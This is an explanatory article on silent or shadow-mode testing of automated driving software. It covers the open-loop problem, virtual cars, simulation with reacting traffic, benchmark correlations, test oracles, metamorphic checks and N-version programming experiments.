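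Customers also switch between manual and automated driving during a trip, so the recording has to include whether the person or the system was driving. Suppose a candidate disagrees with human drivers twice an hour and with its predecessor once every two hours. If customers use the predecessor for 20% of their driving time, the combined rate is 1.7 disagreements an hour. If that share rises to 60%, the rate falls to 1.1, although the candidate hasn't changed.

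### Testing perception alone or the whole driving function

Silent testing can be done without a complete driving system. *Verification and validation* defines it as testing "partial functions or capabilities" in the background, and the Darmstadt researchers used separate designs for perception and for whole systems.

A perception test is simpler because it needs no virtual car. A program that finds lane markings doesn't steer, so the next image is a valid test input whatever the program reported for the last one. But a human driver doesn't report where the lane markings are, so the tester needs another measure of quality, such as agreement with a map or consistency over time. If the detected lane widens from 3.5 to 5 metres between two images taken 40 milliseconds apart, the program has almost certainly made a mistake.

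Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, tried this on a lane-marking detector. SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality" and concerns dangers that arise although nothing has broken, as when low sun hides the markings. They turned images from a dataset into adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a program, and their measures of quality picked out cases that the detector handled badly. This is good evidence that the measures respond to errors, but it was, in Bertolino and colleagues' terms, a laboratory test of a method meant for the field. It used prepared images, and a detector may fail in other ways on a wet road at night.

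In the 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues tested whole driving functions in two simulated cases and one with real driving. They could assess the virtual car's safety during the drive in all three, and the triggers found critical situations. Simulated cases are useful for checking the triggers because engineers know the true position of every object and can tell whether a trigger fired for the right reason. Three cases are enough to show that the parts work together, but too few to estimate reliably how many dangerous situations the triggers would miss in a year of traffic, or how many harmless ones they would record.

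The 2024 study added field experiments in which pedestrians crossed a road in front of the car, with varying degrees of danger. Wang and colleagues ran several virtual cars at once with different starting states, so one real crossing served as several tests. Even if the real car has plenty of time to stop, a virtual car that starts further ahead or at a higher speed may not.

This was especially helpful with *false positives*, objects that the perception stage reports but that aren't there. Suppose a reflection looks like an obstacle 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs to brake at only 2.4 m/s² to stop in time, so the trigger may not fire. A virtual car 20 metres further along would need to brake at 4.8 m/s², which could cause a rear-end collision in real traffic. But the researchers set up the crossings themselves, so the experiments don't measure how often a fleet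 of ordinary cars would encounter such situations.

Perception tests and whole-function tests find different faults. Driving software usually tracks objects from one image to the next, and Su points out that tracking can hide a detector's mistakes. If the detector loses a cyclist for two images out of 25, the tracker fills the gap and the steering doesn't change. A comparator that examines only steering and braking records nothing, although the same weakness could be dangerous if the detector lost the cyclist for two seconds. According to Su, some companies therefore look for sudden jumps between the detector's output and the tracker's, but this takes a lot of labour. Perception tests, by contrast, flag even errors that would never affect the driving, such as a missed marking on the far side of the road.

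### Steering by hand beside the automation

Comparing a person's steering with a computer's is difficult in an ordinary car because both turn the same steering wheel, and a sensor on the steering column measures their combined effect. Schwarz's Shadow System separates the two with a component called the Shadow Steering Wheel. *Identifying real-world problems with automated vehicles by detecting behavioral differences* (2023) describes how the system measures the two sets of movements independently, using the human driver as the reference. The system is also independent of the vehicle's own control software, so in principle an inspector could use it on a car without needing the manufacturer's code.

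A companion paper, *Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* (2023), explains that the person and the car can both carry out commands without affecting each other, up to a defined safety range. The person can take control at any time. The automation seems to steer the real car during the comparison, since the person is there to correct dangerous situations. If so, the human is the silent driver, which reverses the roles in Wang's design.

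When the automation drives and the person's steering serves as the reference, the test is closed-loop, so testers see the consequences of the automation's decisions. This also brings back the risk, because a bad command moves a real car until the driver intervenes. The person's steering becomes a less reliable reference as the automation diverges from what they would have done. If the automation drifts half a metre to the right, the person steers to correct a position they would not have chosen.

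Some authors use "shadow driving" for a practice that gives the automation even more control. DeKort (2019), in *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, applies the term to road tests in which a person in the driver's seat lets go of the wheel and watches how the system under test performs. DeKort objects that such tests depend on the person reacting fast enough to prevent an accident, and recommends simulation instead. The objection doesn't apply to silent testing, because there the system under test doesn't control the car. Since "shadow" miles can refer to either kind of test, readers have to check whether the person or the system was steering.

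### What companies do

In a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles about the year to 1 December 2017, Tesla described shadow mode as features that run "in the background". In the passages that Automotive Testing Technology International published, Tesla also said that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were doing this during normal driving and sending it data over the air.

The letter also shows why silent testing doesn't appear in public reports. Companies in California's testing programme report *disengagements*, moments when an automated test vehicle hands control back to a person or the person takes over. Tesla had none to report because it hadn't tested any cars in autonomous mode on the state's public roads that year. Its customers' cars didn't count as autonomous vehicles under California law. A candidate version could therefore disagree with thousands of drivers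 a day without any of those disagreements appearing in the state's records. The published passages don't include how often Tesla's software disagreed with drivers or what the company changed as a result.

According to Su, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told a conference in 2021 that Tesla had developed 221 triggers, many of which had nothing to do with the driver's behaviour. One fired when the radar detected an object and the camera didn't. Another fired when the box that the software draws around an object shook too much from image to image. Much of what Tesla called shadow mode was therefore used to collect training data for perception, rather than to compare the computer's driving with a human's.

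Tesla seems to have continued the practice with newer software. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla rolls out the 2026.8.6 update, which hints at FSD v14 launch* appeared while European customers were still waiting to use Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance package. It reported that some owners had received confirmation that version 14 was already installed in their cars, and took a change in the on-screen display as a sign that the software was running in the background. This evidence is weak, because software can be installed without running, and a changed display doesn't show that the car compares the software's decisions with the driver's or sends anything back.

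Other manufacturers also advertise shadow mode, but managers and engineers in the Chinese industry told Su that carmakers there usually meant only the comparison with a human driver. Hardware was also an obstacle, because most cars with partial automation then used Mobileye's EyeQ4 chip, on which carmakers couldn't run their own shadow software. Each car would have needed a second chip, so Su expected carmakers to equip only a few cars. The XPeng P7 and the Lexus LS were the only production cars Su knew of with more open NVIDIA chips. Su wrote this not long after Karpathy's talk, and newer chips may well have removed the problem.

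The recordings were often of little use. Comparing only the final paths doesn't show which stage of the software caused a disagreement, so engineers have to work backwards by hand. Su gives the example of an unexpected emergency stop. Perception is at fault if it reported an obstacle that wasn't there. If it reported the scene correctly and the software braked because it expected a neighbouring vehicle to cut in, the error was in prediction. Many apparent planning errors turned out to be perception errors, after the company had already paid to transmit and store the recordings.

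Recordings from today's cars may also be unsuitable for future cars. Su reports doubts in the industry about whether data from cars with simple sensors can train fully automated cars with better ones. Reis and colleagues note more generally that a different sensor set-up or calibration limits the reuse of a dataset.

A company has to reconstruct a recorded scene in a simulator to test a corrected version on it. Su found that only a few companies could do this with real road data. Some carmakers that had announced a shadow mode later admitted that their collected data had "not been activated".

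## What can be learned after the shadow would have driven differently?

During a silent test, the sensors record the results of the real driver's actions. Once the shadow copy would have driven differently, its inputs are no longer the ones it would have received if it had been in control. This limitation is called the *open-loop problem*.

Suppose a driver holds 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a motorway while the shadow copy brakes at 2 m/s² for three seconds. The virtual car, which carries out the shadow copy's commands in simulation, ends up

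$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 3^2 = 9 \text{ metres}$$

behind the real one and 6 m/s slower. Another car has been following the real one at the same speed, 20 metres behind it. That follower is now only 11 metres behind the virtual car, and if neither changes speed, it will hit the virtual car in $11/6 \approx 1.8$ seconds.

This collision happens only because the recording can't react. The follower never slowed down because the car ahead of it never did. If the real car had braked, the driver behind would have seen its brake lights. If that driver had then braked just as hard one second later, the gap would have shrunk from 20 metres to 14 and stayed there.

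A recording can also hide a danger. If the shadow copy cuts in just ahead of another car, the recorded car drives on as before, but a real driver might have swerved into the next lane.

The recording loses its usefulness gradually, because lane markings and parked cars never react and other drivers need time to react. In the first second of braking, the virtual car falls only one metre behind the real one, and the driver behind would hardly have begun to respond. After that, the recorded traffic differs more and more from the traffic the shadow copy would have met.

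Comparing only commands, without a virtual car, doesn't solve the problem, because every new image is still taken from the real car's position rather than from where the shadow copy would have driven. Engineers learn that the shadow copy would have started to brake, but not when it would have stopped braking.

### Moving the measurements to the virtual car

In Wang's design for silent testing, the system recalculates the position of every detected object as seen from the virtual car, and the shadow copy plans its next command from these converted positions. The conversion is ordinary geometry. Let $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ be the positions of the real and virtual cars on a map, $\theta_r$ and $\theta_v$ their headings, and $R(\theta)$ a rotation by the angle $\theta$. An object at position $\mathbf{p}$ relative to the real car has the position

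$$\mathbf{p}' = R(-\theta_v)\left(\mathbf{r} + R(\theta_r)\,\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{v}\right)$$

relative to the virtual car. On the straight motorway this reduces to $9 - 20 = -11$, so the follower is 11 metres behind.

That distance is correct for the recorded follower, but the follower still doesn't react. Wang keeps this error small by discarding each virtual car at the end of its lifetime and starting new ones from the real car's state. In the example, the false collision comes 4.8 seconds after the shadow copy starts to brake. A virtual car that starts when the braking does and has a three-second lifetime ends its run with the follower 11 metres away. The follower could still avoid it by braking gently, at $6^2/(2 \times 11) \approx 1.6$ m/s², so a trigger based on the necessary braking wouldn't fire. One second later the necessary braking is 3.6 m/s², and a virtual car with a longer lifetime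 might cause a false alarm.

Short lifetimes have a price, because some bad decisions take time to become dangerous. Let $L$ be the lifetime, $B$ the birth cycle (the interval between new virtual cars) and $d$ the time from the decision to the danger. When the decision falls due, the youngest virtual car is at most $B$ seconds old and has at least $L - B$ seconds left. The test is therefore sure to cover the danger only if

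$$d \le L - B.$$

If each shadow copy runs for six seconds and a new one starts every two, the test catches dangers that develop within four seconds. A candidate that takes 20 seconds to get into trouble looks fine in every run, because each restart puts it back where the real driver was.

Geometry also can't supply what the real sensors never detected. Suppose the real car stays behind a lorry while the virtual car pulls out to overtake. The virtual car would see the left lane clearly, perhaps with a broken-down car in it, but the lorry blocks the real camera's view, so there is no data for the part of the road the virtual car drives into. Conversion is harder still for a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it has no list of objects to convert. Engineers would have to generate a new image from the virtual car's viewpoint.

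The measurements contain errors, some of which engineers can correct afterwards from a recording. Winner, Xiong and Wang (2021), in *Reduction of Uncertainties for Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Under Parallel Simulations*, split silent testing into two parts. The car compares the two paths during the drive, and engineers later assess the automated driver's safety on a corrected record. They use earlier and later measurements to decide whether a briefly detected object existed. They also smooth its position and speed using later data, which the car didn't have at that moment.

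Winner and colleagues assess danger using the remaining sideways distance and the *inverse time to collision*, which is the closing speed divided by the distance. For the follower this is $6/11 \approx 0.55$ per second. They report that the corrections greatly reduced doubts about which objects existed, and that they found critical situations in the case they studied. However, more accurate measurements don't make the follower brake, so the false collision would remain after the correction.

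Nobody can check a judgment about the virtual car's safety against the original drive, because no real car took the virtual car's path. It is therefore unknown how often a dangerous situation for the virtual car would have been dangerous in reality.

### Letting the surrounding traffic react

Alexander König, working with BMW, developed a method he called *passive HAD* (highly automated driving), in which the other drivers can respond to the automated function's choice. When that choice differs from the human driver's, a traffic simulation continues the scene in place of the recording.

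The method went through several versions. Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, used later parts of the recording to identify what each surrounding driver intended to do. Koenig, Witzlsperger and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of HAD validation and passive HAD as a concept*, matched a separate driver model to each of them. The fullest account is the German dissertation by König (2021), *Absicherung hochautomatisierten Fahrens durch passiven virtuellen Dauerlauftest*. There the method has five steps:

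1. *Detect a difference.* A simulation starts only when the function and the driver choose different lanes.
2. *Rebuild the scene.* The simulation takes the road and the starting positions of all vehicles from the sensor data. Because it runs after the drive, it can also use later measurements, for example to fill in the path of a car that another vehicle hid for a moment.
3. *Assign driver models.* Each surrounding vehicle gets a model for speed and distance and another for lane changes.
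4. *Simulate.* The automated function drives its own car, and the modelled drivers respond.
5. *Assess the danger.* The system scores the outcome from 0 to 10 on several measures, including the time to collision, the time left for emergency braking, and how close the acceleration comes to the physical limit. The highest score counts, so one bad value is enough to mark the scene as critical.

Speed is modelled with Wiedemann's long-established model, in which a driver drives freely, approaches the car ahead, follows it or brakes. König fits the model's settings to the sensor recordings of each driver. For lane changes, the system chooses from a library of neural networks, each trained on a particular type of driver.

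With a suitable model, the follower in the example brakes when the virtual car does, and the false collision disappears. But step 1 would never have started this simulation, because both cars stay in the same lane. König argues that speed differences below the German system's limit of 130 km/h don't quickly change how much room other drivers have. The example counts against this, since three seconds of moderate braking nearly halve the follower's gap. Needless braking is also one of the faults engineers most want to find. König notes that speed differences could also serve as a trigger.

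Fitting a model to a stranger's driving is difficult because the sensors observe each driver only briefly. König's test car could sense about 100 metres ahead and behind, so a car overtaking it at a relative speed of 5 m/s would be in range for 40 seconds. König estimates the speed a driver wants from the highest speed they reached in the scene. If a driver was stuck behind a lorry at 80 km/h, the estimate would therefore be 80 km/h, even if the lorry moved out of the way in the simulation. The models also represent how a driver anticipates other people's moves only as far as the networks happen to have learned it.

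König tested the lane-change models most thoroughly. He first simulated 50 vehicles on a motorway for 60,000 seconds and trained three kinds of model to distinguish between keeping the lane, moving left and moving right. He scored them by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. A deep neural network scored 0.991, a hidden Markov model 0.935 and a Bayesian network 0.921. The neural network classified 3,400 moments in 2 seconds, whereas the Bayesian network took 279 seconds.

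He then continued training the neural network on data from nine real motorway drives totalling 1,100 km. Its score fell to 0.918, and he suspects this was partly because real sensor data are worse and reach only 100 metres. Five further networks, each adapted to one type of driver, scored between 0.926 and 0.985. Models adapted to a type of driver thus describe drivers better than a general one, although nine drives can't cover many types.

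A model that scores well on single decisions can still produce odd traffic. Suppose it wrongly starts a lane change in 1% of its decisions and makes one decision every 0.3 seconds. If its errors were independent, 28% of simulated cars would make a wrong lane change within ten seconds. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but with six surrounding cars there are still many chances for one of them to do something its real driver wouldn't have done.

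König proposes a sensible check on the driver models. When the function and the driver agree, the recording already shows the outcome, so engineers can simulate the scene and compare the result with it. If the two differ, they train another driver model on the recording. But the check covers only situations in which the real car did what the function would have done, so it can't show that the follower's model responds correctly to braking that never took place.

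To evaluate the whole method, König rebuilt four simulated scenes and one real one, and tested the danger scores on a fault-free and a faulty drive. He reports that the method found wrong decisions that would have led to critical situations. These results show that the parts work together, but not how many wrong decisions the method would miss on ordinary roads, or how many good ones it would flag as wrong.

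### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

If a system's scores on recordings predicted how well it drives when it is in control, engineers could often do without closed-loop tests. The best recent comparison, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch, 2026), collects published results for driving systems that other researchers had tested both ways.

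The open-loop results come from NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a system plans a path for the next four seconds of a real recording. The surrounding traffic moves as recorded whatever the system does. This resembles Wang's virtual car with a lifetime of four seconds, except that the system plans only once. The closed-loop results come from Bench2Drive, where a system drives 220 short routes in a simulator and the other vehicles react. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

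NAVSIM's main score, with each part expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

$$N \times A \times \frac{5T + 2C + 5P}{12}.$$

$N$ stands for avoiding collisions that are the system's fault, $A$ for staying on the drivable area, $T$ for keeping enough time before a possible collision, $C$ for comfort and $P$ for progress along the route. The researchers compared this score and its parts with the driving score by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two measures rank the systems in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

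| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score | Systems compared |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | −0.36 | 7 |
| Avoiding collisions ($N$) | 0.45 | 8 |
| Time to collision ($T$) | 0.59 | 8 |
| Staying on the drivable area ($A$) | 0.71 | 8 |
| Progress ($P$) | 0.83 | 8 |
| Combined NAVSIM score | 0.90 | 8 |

A smaller distance from the human path should go with better driving, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1 in the top row. The reported −0.36 is weak, and the seven pairs of values in the paper give −0.14. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score. This matters for silent testing because a simple comparator measures that same distance.

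Researchers had doubted this measure for some time. In a 2023 competition, Dauner and colleagues found that the system that scored best in open loop did poorly in closed loop. A year later, Li and colleagues matched the best open-loop results with a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration and no information about the road.

The combined score did much better because it measures safety and progress instead of resemblance to a person. But by the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.90 from only eight systems is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Repeated closed-loop runs of the same system also differ by about five points, which is more than the gap between some neighbours in the ranking.

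The low figure for collisions probably reflects how little the eight systems differed on that measure, since all of them scored between 97.8% and 99.5%. Multiplying only $A$ by $P$, without the collision measure, gave the same correlation of 0.90. Avoiding collisions would probably have mattered more if the researchers had included a system that often crashed.

The most interesting exception is SafeDrive, which scored best on $N$, $A$ and $T$ but ranked third in open loop and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues at Bosch attribute the drop to penalties for slow driving, but they describe the version of Bench2Drive behind these results as reporting slow driving separately from the driving score. More convincingly, they also suggest that a car that keeps away from everyone can score well in recorded traffic but may never find a gap in traffic that reacts to it.

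They also suspect a *snowball effect*. A system that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses perhaps 2% of one part of its open-loop score. Over several minutes, driving this slowly makes it miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. Their data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they compared published scores and ran no experiments.

A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), adds two reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results differ, both unrelated to other drivers' reactions. Open-loop scores often penalise a good alternative to what the human driver did, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller that turns a planned path into steering, which an open-loop test never uses. The survey recommends supporting any claim with at least one score from real recordings and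 one from a closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

The Bosch researchers cite work by Waymo in which, within a single family of network designs, closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop errors fell. The relationship did not hold across different designs. The candidate in a shadow run often has the same design as its predecessor, so a better open-loop score may be stronger evidence of fewer closed-loop failures there than in a comparison of unrelated systems. Developers who have replaced the network with a new design can't count on this relationship.

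### The gap between simulation and reality

The closed-loop results in that comparison and the outcomes in passive HAD both come from simulation. Simulation lets other traffic react, but those reactions may be wrong.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulation can mislead. If it is easier than the real world, it creates *false confidence*, because failures don't show up. If it is harder, it creates *false alarms*, and engineers spend their time on faults of the simulator. The follower on the motorway can cause either. The recorded one never brakes, which gives a false alarm, but a model that always brakes in time would hide the fault in a candidate that stops for no reason.

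Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of this gap, selected from 4,195 publications. About three quarters of the studies tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of evidence: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that real-world content in a simulation doesn't by itself show that the system will behave as it would on the road. This caution applies to passive HAD, which König considers highly valid because each simulation starts from a real traffic scene. The starting situation is representative, but models generate everything that happens after it.

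An experiment with a small model car indicates which parts of a simulation matter most. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a track four metres across in a laboratory and a digital twin of both the car and the track. They ran hundreds of tests with obstacles on straights and bends, and later in a second room with an unfamiliar background. Two kinds of driving software took part, one with separate stages and one that turned images directly into commands. Each drove under four conditions:

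- In *pure simulation*, both the car and its sensor data were artificial.
- With the *vehicle in the loop*, the real car moved on the track but received simulated images.
- In *mixed reality*, the real car received real images into which the researchers had inserted virtual objects.
- In the *real-world* tests, nothing was simulated.

Mixed reality came closest to the real-world tests and reproduced failures that the other two methods missed. Differences in sensor data changed the driving more than differences in how the car moved. The tests were small-scale and indoors, so the result may not fully apply to motorways, but it suggests that engineers should keep using real sensor data for as long as they can.

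Silent testing does this well up to the moment of disagreement, because until then the shadow copy works on real images from a real road. After that, König's simulation gives the function a list of objects and their movements, which avoids having to draw realistic images but also bypasses the perception stage. A newer option is neural rendering, in which a network learns a scene from recordings and generates the view from another position. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues still class such images as synthetic, even if they look real.

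### Which faults remain visible

Some faults can be detected without a closed loop. A missed lane marking is one example, because the detector that Wang and colleagues tested doesn't steer the car. The shadow copy's first wrong reaction can also be detected, because at that moment the copy is still in the same situation as the driver. For example, a command to accelerate towards a red light is enough to show the mistake.

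| Fault in the candidate | Comparing commands | Virtual car in recorded traffic | Simulation with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to detect an object | Visible if the driver reacts to the object | Visible if other data reveal the object | Visible if the rebuilt scene contains the object |
| Reacts wrongly at first | Visible | Visible | Visible if the reaction starts a simulation |
| Drifts slowly off course | Easy to miss | Visible within the lifetime | Visible if the vehicle model is accurate |
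| Provokes a dangerous reaction | Hidden | Hidden | Visible if the driver models are accurate |
| Misreads the scene from a place the real car never reached | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden without realistic sensor data |

Slow drift shows why comparing commands isn't enough. Suppose a candidate lets the car point half a degree to the right of the lane's direction. At 25 m/s, the car moves sideways by 0.22 metres a second, and if it is 1.9 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it reaches the marking after 3.7 seconds. But the person driving keeps the real car straight and central, so a comparison of commands only ever shows a slight difference in steering. Engineers also can't see whether the candidate would have detected the drift and corrected it.

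Closing the loop can also hide a fault that comparing commands would reveal. If a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes, the comparison shows that the shadow copy didn't. But if engineers rebuild the scene from sensor data in which the software missed the pedestrian, the simulated road is empty and the software drives along it safely. König acknowledges that passive HAD only partly exposes perception errors. If the software detects the pedestrian in later images, the system can infer where they were a moment earlier. If it never does, engineers would need a separate set of reference sensors to include the pedestrian in the simulation.

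## How can a tester tell whether the shadow or the live system was wrong?

Suppose a car's software brakes for an overhead sign because it mistakes the sign for an obstacle. If engineers run an identical copy beside it, and the same inputs always produce the same outputs, the copy will make the same mistake. Comparing the two can reveal a damaged memory chip or a timing problem, but not a design fault, because both have the same design. To find design faults, engineers have to vary the software version, its input, or the check they apply to the output.

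When the shadow copy and the live system disagree, either one may be wrong, both may be wrong, or both may have made acceptable choices. Some systems can respond safely without anyone determining which. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the Airbus A310, where two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land safely. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals, which turned red when the programs disagreed. In a shadow run, engineers want to repair the faulty version, so they need an oracle to identify it.

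### What the common oracles miss

| Oracle | Dangerous errors it misses | Harmless differences it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | Errors the driver makes too | Another safe path |
| Previous version | Inherited faults | Improvements |
| Fixed safety rules | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Justified exceptions |
| Time to collision | Following too closely at equal speed | Oncoming traffic on a bend |
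| Metamorphic relation | Errors that change consistently with the input | Cases where the relation doesn't hold |

In a car, the human driver is the obvious oracle but an imperfect one, because people speed, look at their phones and brake late. If a driver brakes too late for a pedestrian and the shadow would have braked in time, the log records a disagreement in which the driver was wrong. Two good drivers can also differ without either being wrong, as when one waits behind a cyclist and another overtakes with plenty of room.

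Agreement with the driver is also weak evidence, because a small network by Li and colleagues matched recorded human driving as well as the best systems did, even though it had no information about the road.

The previous version is a better oracle for regressions than for faults in general. If a candidate no longer brakes for overhead signs, it disagrees with the previous version at every sign, and each disagreement is an improvement. These disagreements look much the same as those from a candidate that no longer detects low bridges. Comparing the two versions also doesn't reveal a fault the candidate has inherited, because both behave the same way.

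Engineers can check both systems against fixed rules without needing a second driver. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues replayed recorded messages to robots after altering some of the values. Such tests usually check only whether the software crashes. On an unmanned ground vehicle with a written safety specification, 22 of the 27 faults appeared only as broken safety rules. For four open-source robots, the researchers had to take their rules from public documentation, and only 9 of 34 faults appeared as broken rules. The robots differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but testers can check only the rules that someone has written down. Most systems the team had previously tested had no testable safety specification.

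A badly written rule can miss the danger it is meant to detect. For example, a drone's software might check its northward and eastward speeds separately against a limit of 10 m/s. A drone flying 8 m/s north and 8 m/s east would pass both checks, although it is moving at $\sqrt{8^2 + 8^2} \approx 11.3$ m/s. Zizyte and colleagues found speeding of this kind in ArduPilot, an open-source drone platform. Other rules need exceptions, since a car may have to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry.

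Criticality measures give a number instead of a yes or no. The best known is the *time to collision*. If a car at speed $v_1$ is a distance $x$ behind a vehicle at speed $v_2$, this is

$$\frac{x}{v_1 - v_2}.$$

A car at 25 m/s that is 30 metres behind a lorry at 20 m/s has a time to collision of 6 seconds. Engineers might examine every case where this time is below 2 seconds.

A check on time to collision would miss a car that follows another at the same speed but much too closely. At 25 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. But if the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, they collide 1.2 seconds after the first car starts braking. Dividing the gap by the follower's speed gives 0.2 seconds, which reveals the danger.

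Time to collision also produces false alarms. Two cars that approach each other on a bend at 14 m/s each, 50 metres apart, have a time to collision of 1.8 seconds even if both stay in their lanes. The measure doesn't identify who caused the danger either, since it falls just as low when another driver cuts in as when the candidate drives too close. And if the software fails to detect a cyclist, it has no distance to use in the calculation.

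### Changing the input instead of the version

Testers can also run the same version on two different inputs, as in metamorphic testing. If $f$ is the program, $t$ the change to the input and $g$ the expected change to the output, the *metamorphic relation* is

$$f(t(x)) = g(f(x)).$$

For example, doubling every number in a list should double its standard deviation. In the test with the mirrored camera image, $t$ swaps left and right and $g$ reverses the steering. If the live network steers 4.0° to the left in a bend, a duplicate that receives the mirrored image should steer 4.0° to the right. If it steers only 2.5° to the right, at least one of the outputs is wrong, but testers can't tell from the relation which one, and both may be wrong. Engineers also need a tolerance, perhaps 0.5°, because a network's outputs are never perfectly symmetrical.

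A network that always steers straight ahead passes this test on every image, and so does one that turns half as far as it should in both directions. A network can also fail the test for good reason. In a mirrored image of a German road, traffic drives on the left, so a network that uses oncoming cars to find its lane may be right to steer differently.

Testers can also move an object. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a simulation in which researchers moved roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite one. The planner still swerved as if they blocked its own lane. It had learned to react to roadworks the same way wherever they were. If a shadow copy works from a list of objects, engineers could run the same check during a drive by changing one object's position in the list.

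*Using Runtime Testing to Detect Defects in Applications without Test Oracles* (Murphy and Kaiser, 2008) proposed running such checks inside deployed programs, in a separate process. One example is a program that detects network attacks from how often each byte value occurs in a message. Shuffling the bytes doesn't change these frequencies, so it shouldn't change the program's verdict.

In *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Applications without Test Oracles* (2014), Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues later tested the idea on nine programs, including a text search engine and several machine-learning programs. They planted one fault at a time and discarded the versions that crashed or produced obvious nonsense, which left 1,772 faulty versions. Metamorphic checks during execution caught 1,602 of these (90.4%). Assertions, which are fixed conditions on a program's values, caught 1,498 (84.5%). Together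 they caught 1,684 (95%). Only the metamorphic checks caught 186 of these, and only the assertions caught 82.

One fault made a ranking program skip an item in a list, and only a metamorphic relation caught it. The result stayed within its normal range, but shuffling the list changed which item the program skipped, and so changed the result. Another fault made a program subtract instead of add. An assertion caught the resulting negative frequency, but every metamorphic relation still held.

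Checking relations for individual functions caught many faults that whole-program checks missed. In the attack detector, whole-program checks caught 2 of 40 faults, and function checks caught another 27. Each check took about 3.5 ms in the Java programs and 0.4 ms in the C programs.

A tool derived the relations and assertions from runs of the original programs, and the researchers then used the same data to test the faulty versions. Any fault already in the original programs would therefore have counted as normal behaviour. The experiment also couldn't produce false alarms, because the original programs had satisfied every condition on these data. In the field, some relations that had held only by coincidence would fail on new inputs and cause false alarms.

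### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Comparing two versions works well only if they rarely make the same mistake. Engineers relied on this assumption in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Some also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many cases and accepting every output they agreed on.

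Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Students at the universities of Virginia and California wrote the versions from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A version failed a test if any of its 241 yes-or-no results was wrong.

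Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same test is

$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j),$$

which is one minus the probabilities of no failure and of exactly one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this predicts 127 such tests in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. In two of them, eight versions failed together.

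One pair of versions shows how strong the dependence could be. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from California, failed 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided on about $323 \times 936 / 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 0.3$ tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Two versions that fail on the same test can give different wrong answers, so comparing their outputs would have exposed some of these joint failures.

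Advocates of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had misrepresented it. The experiment tested only whether versions fail independently, and in the original paper Knight and Leveson stated that N-version programming may still work and that their result may not extend to other programs. The versions were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience.

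There is also a theoretical reason to expect shared failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts Eckhardt and Lee's argument that versions may not fail independently even when separate teams write them, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. But on a hard input, both fail with probability $0.1^2 = 1\%$, so they fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

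Littlewood and Miller argued that teams could reduce this overlap by using different development methods. Hatton argued that several versions can be worthwhile even when their failures are correlated. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, objected that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software.

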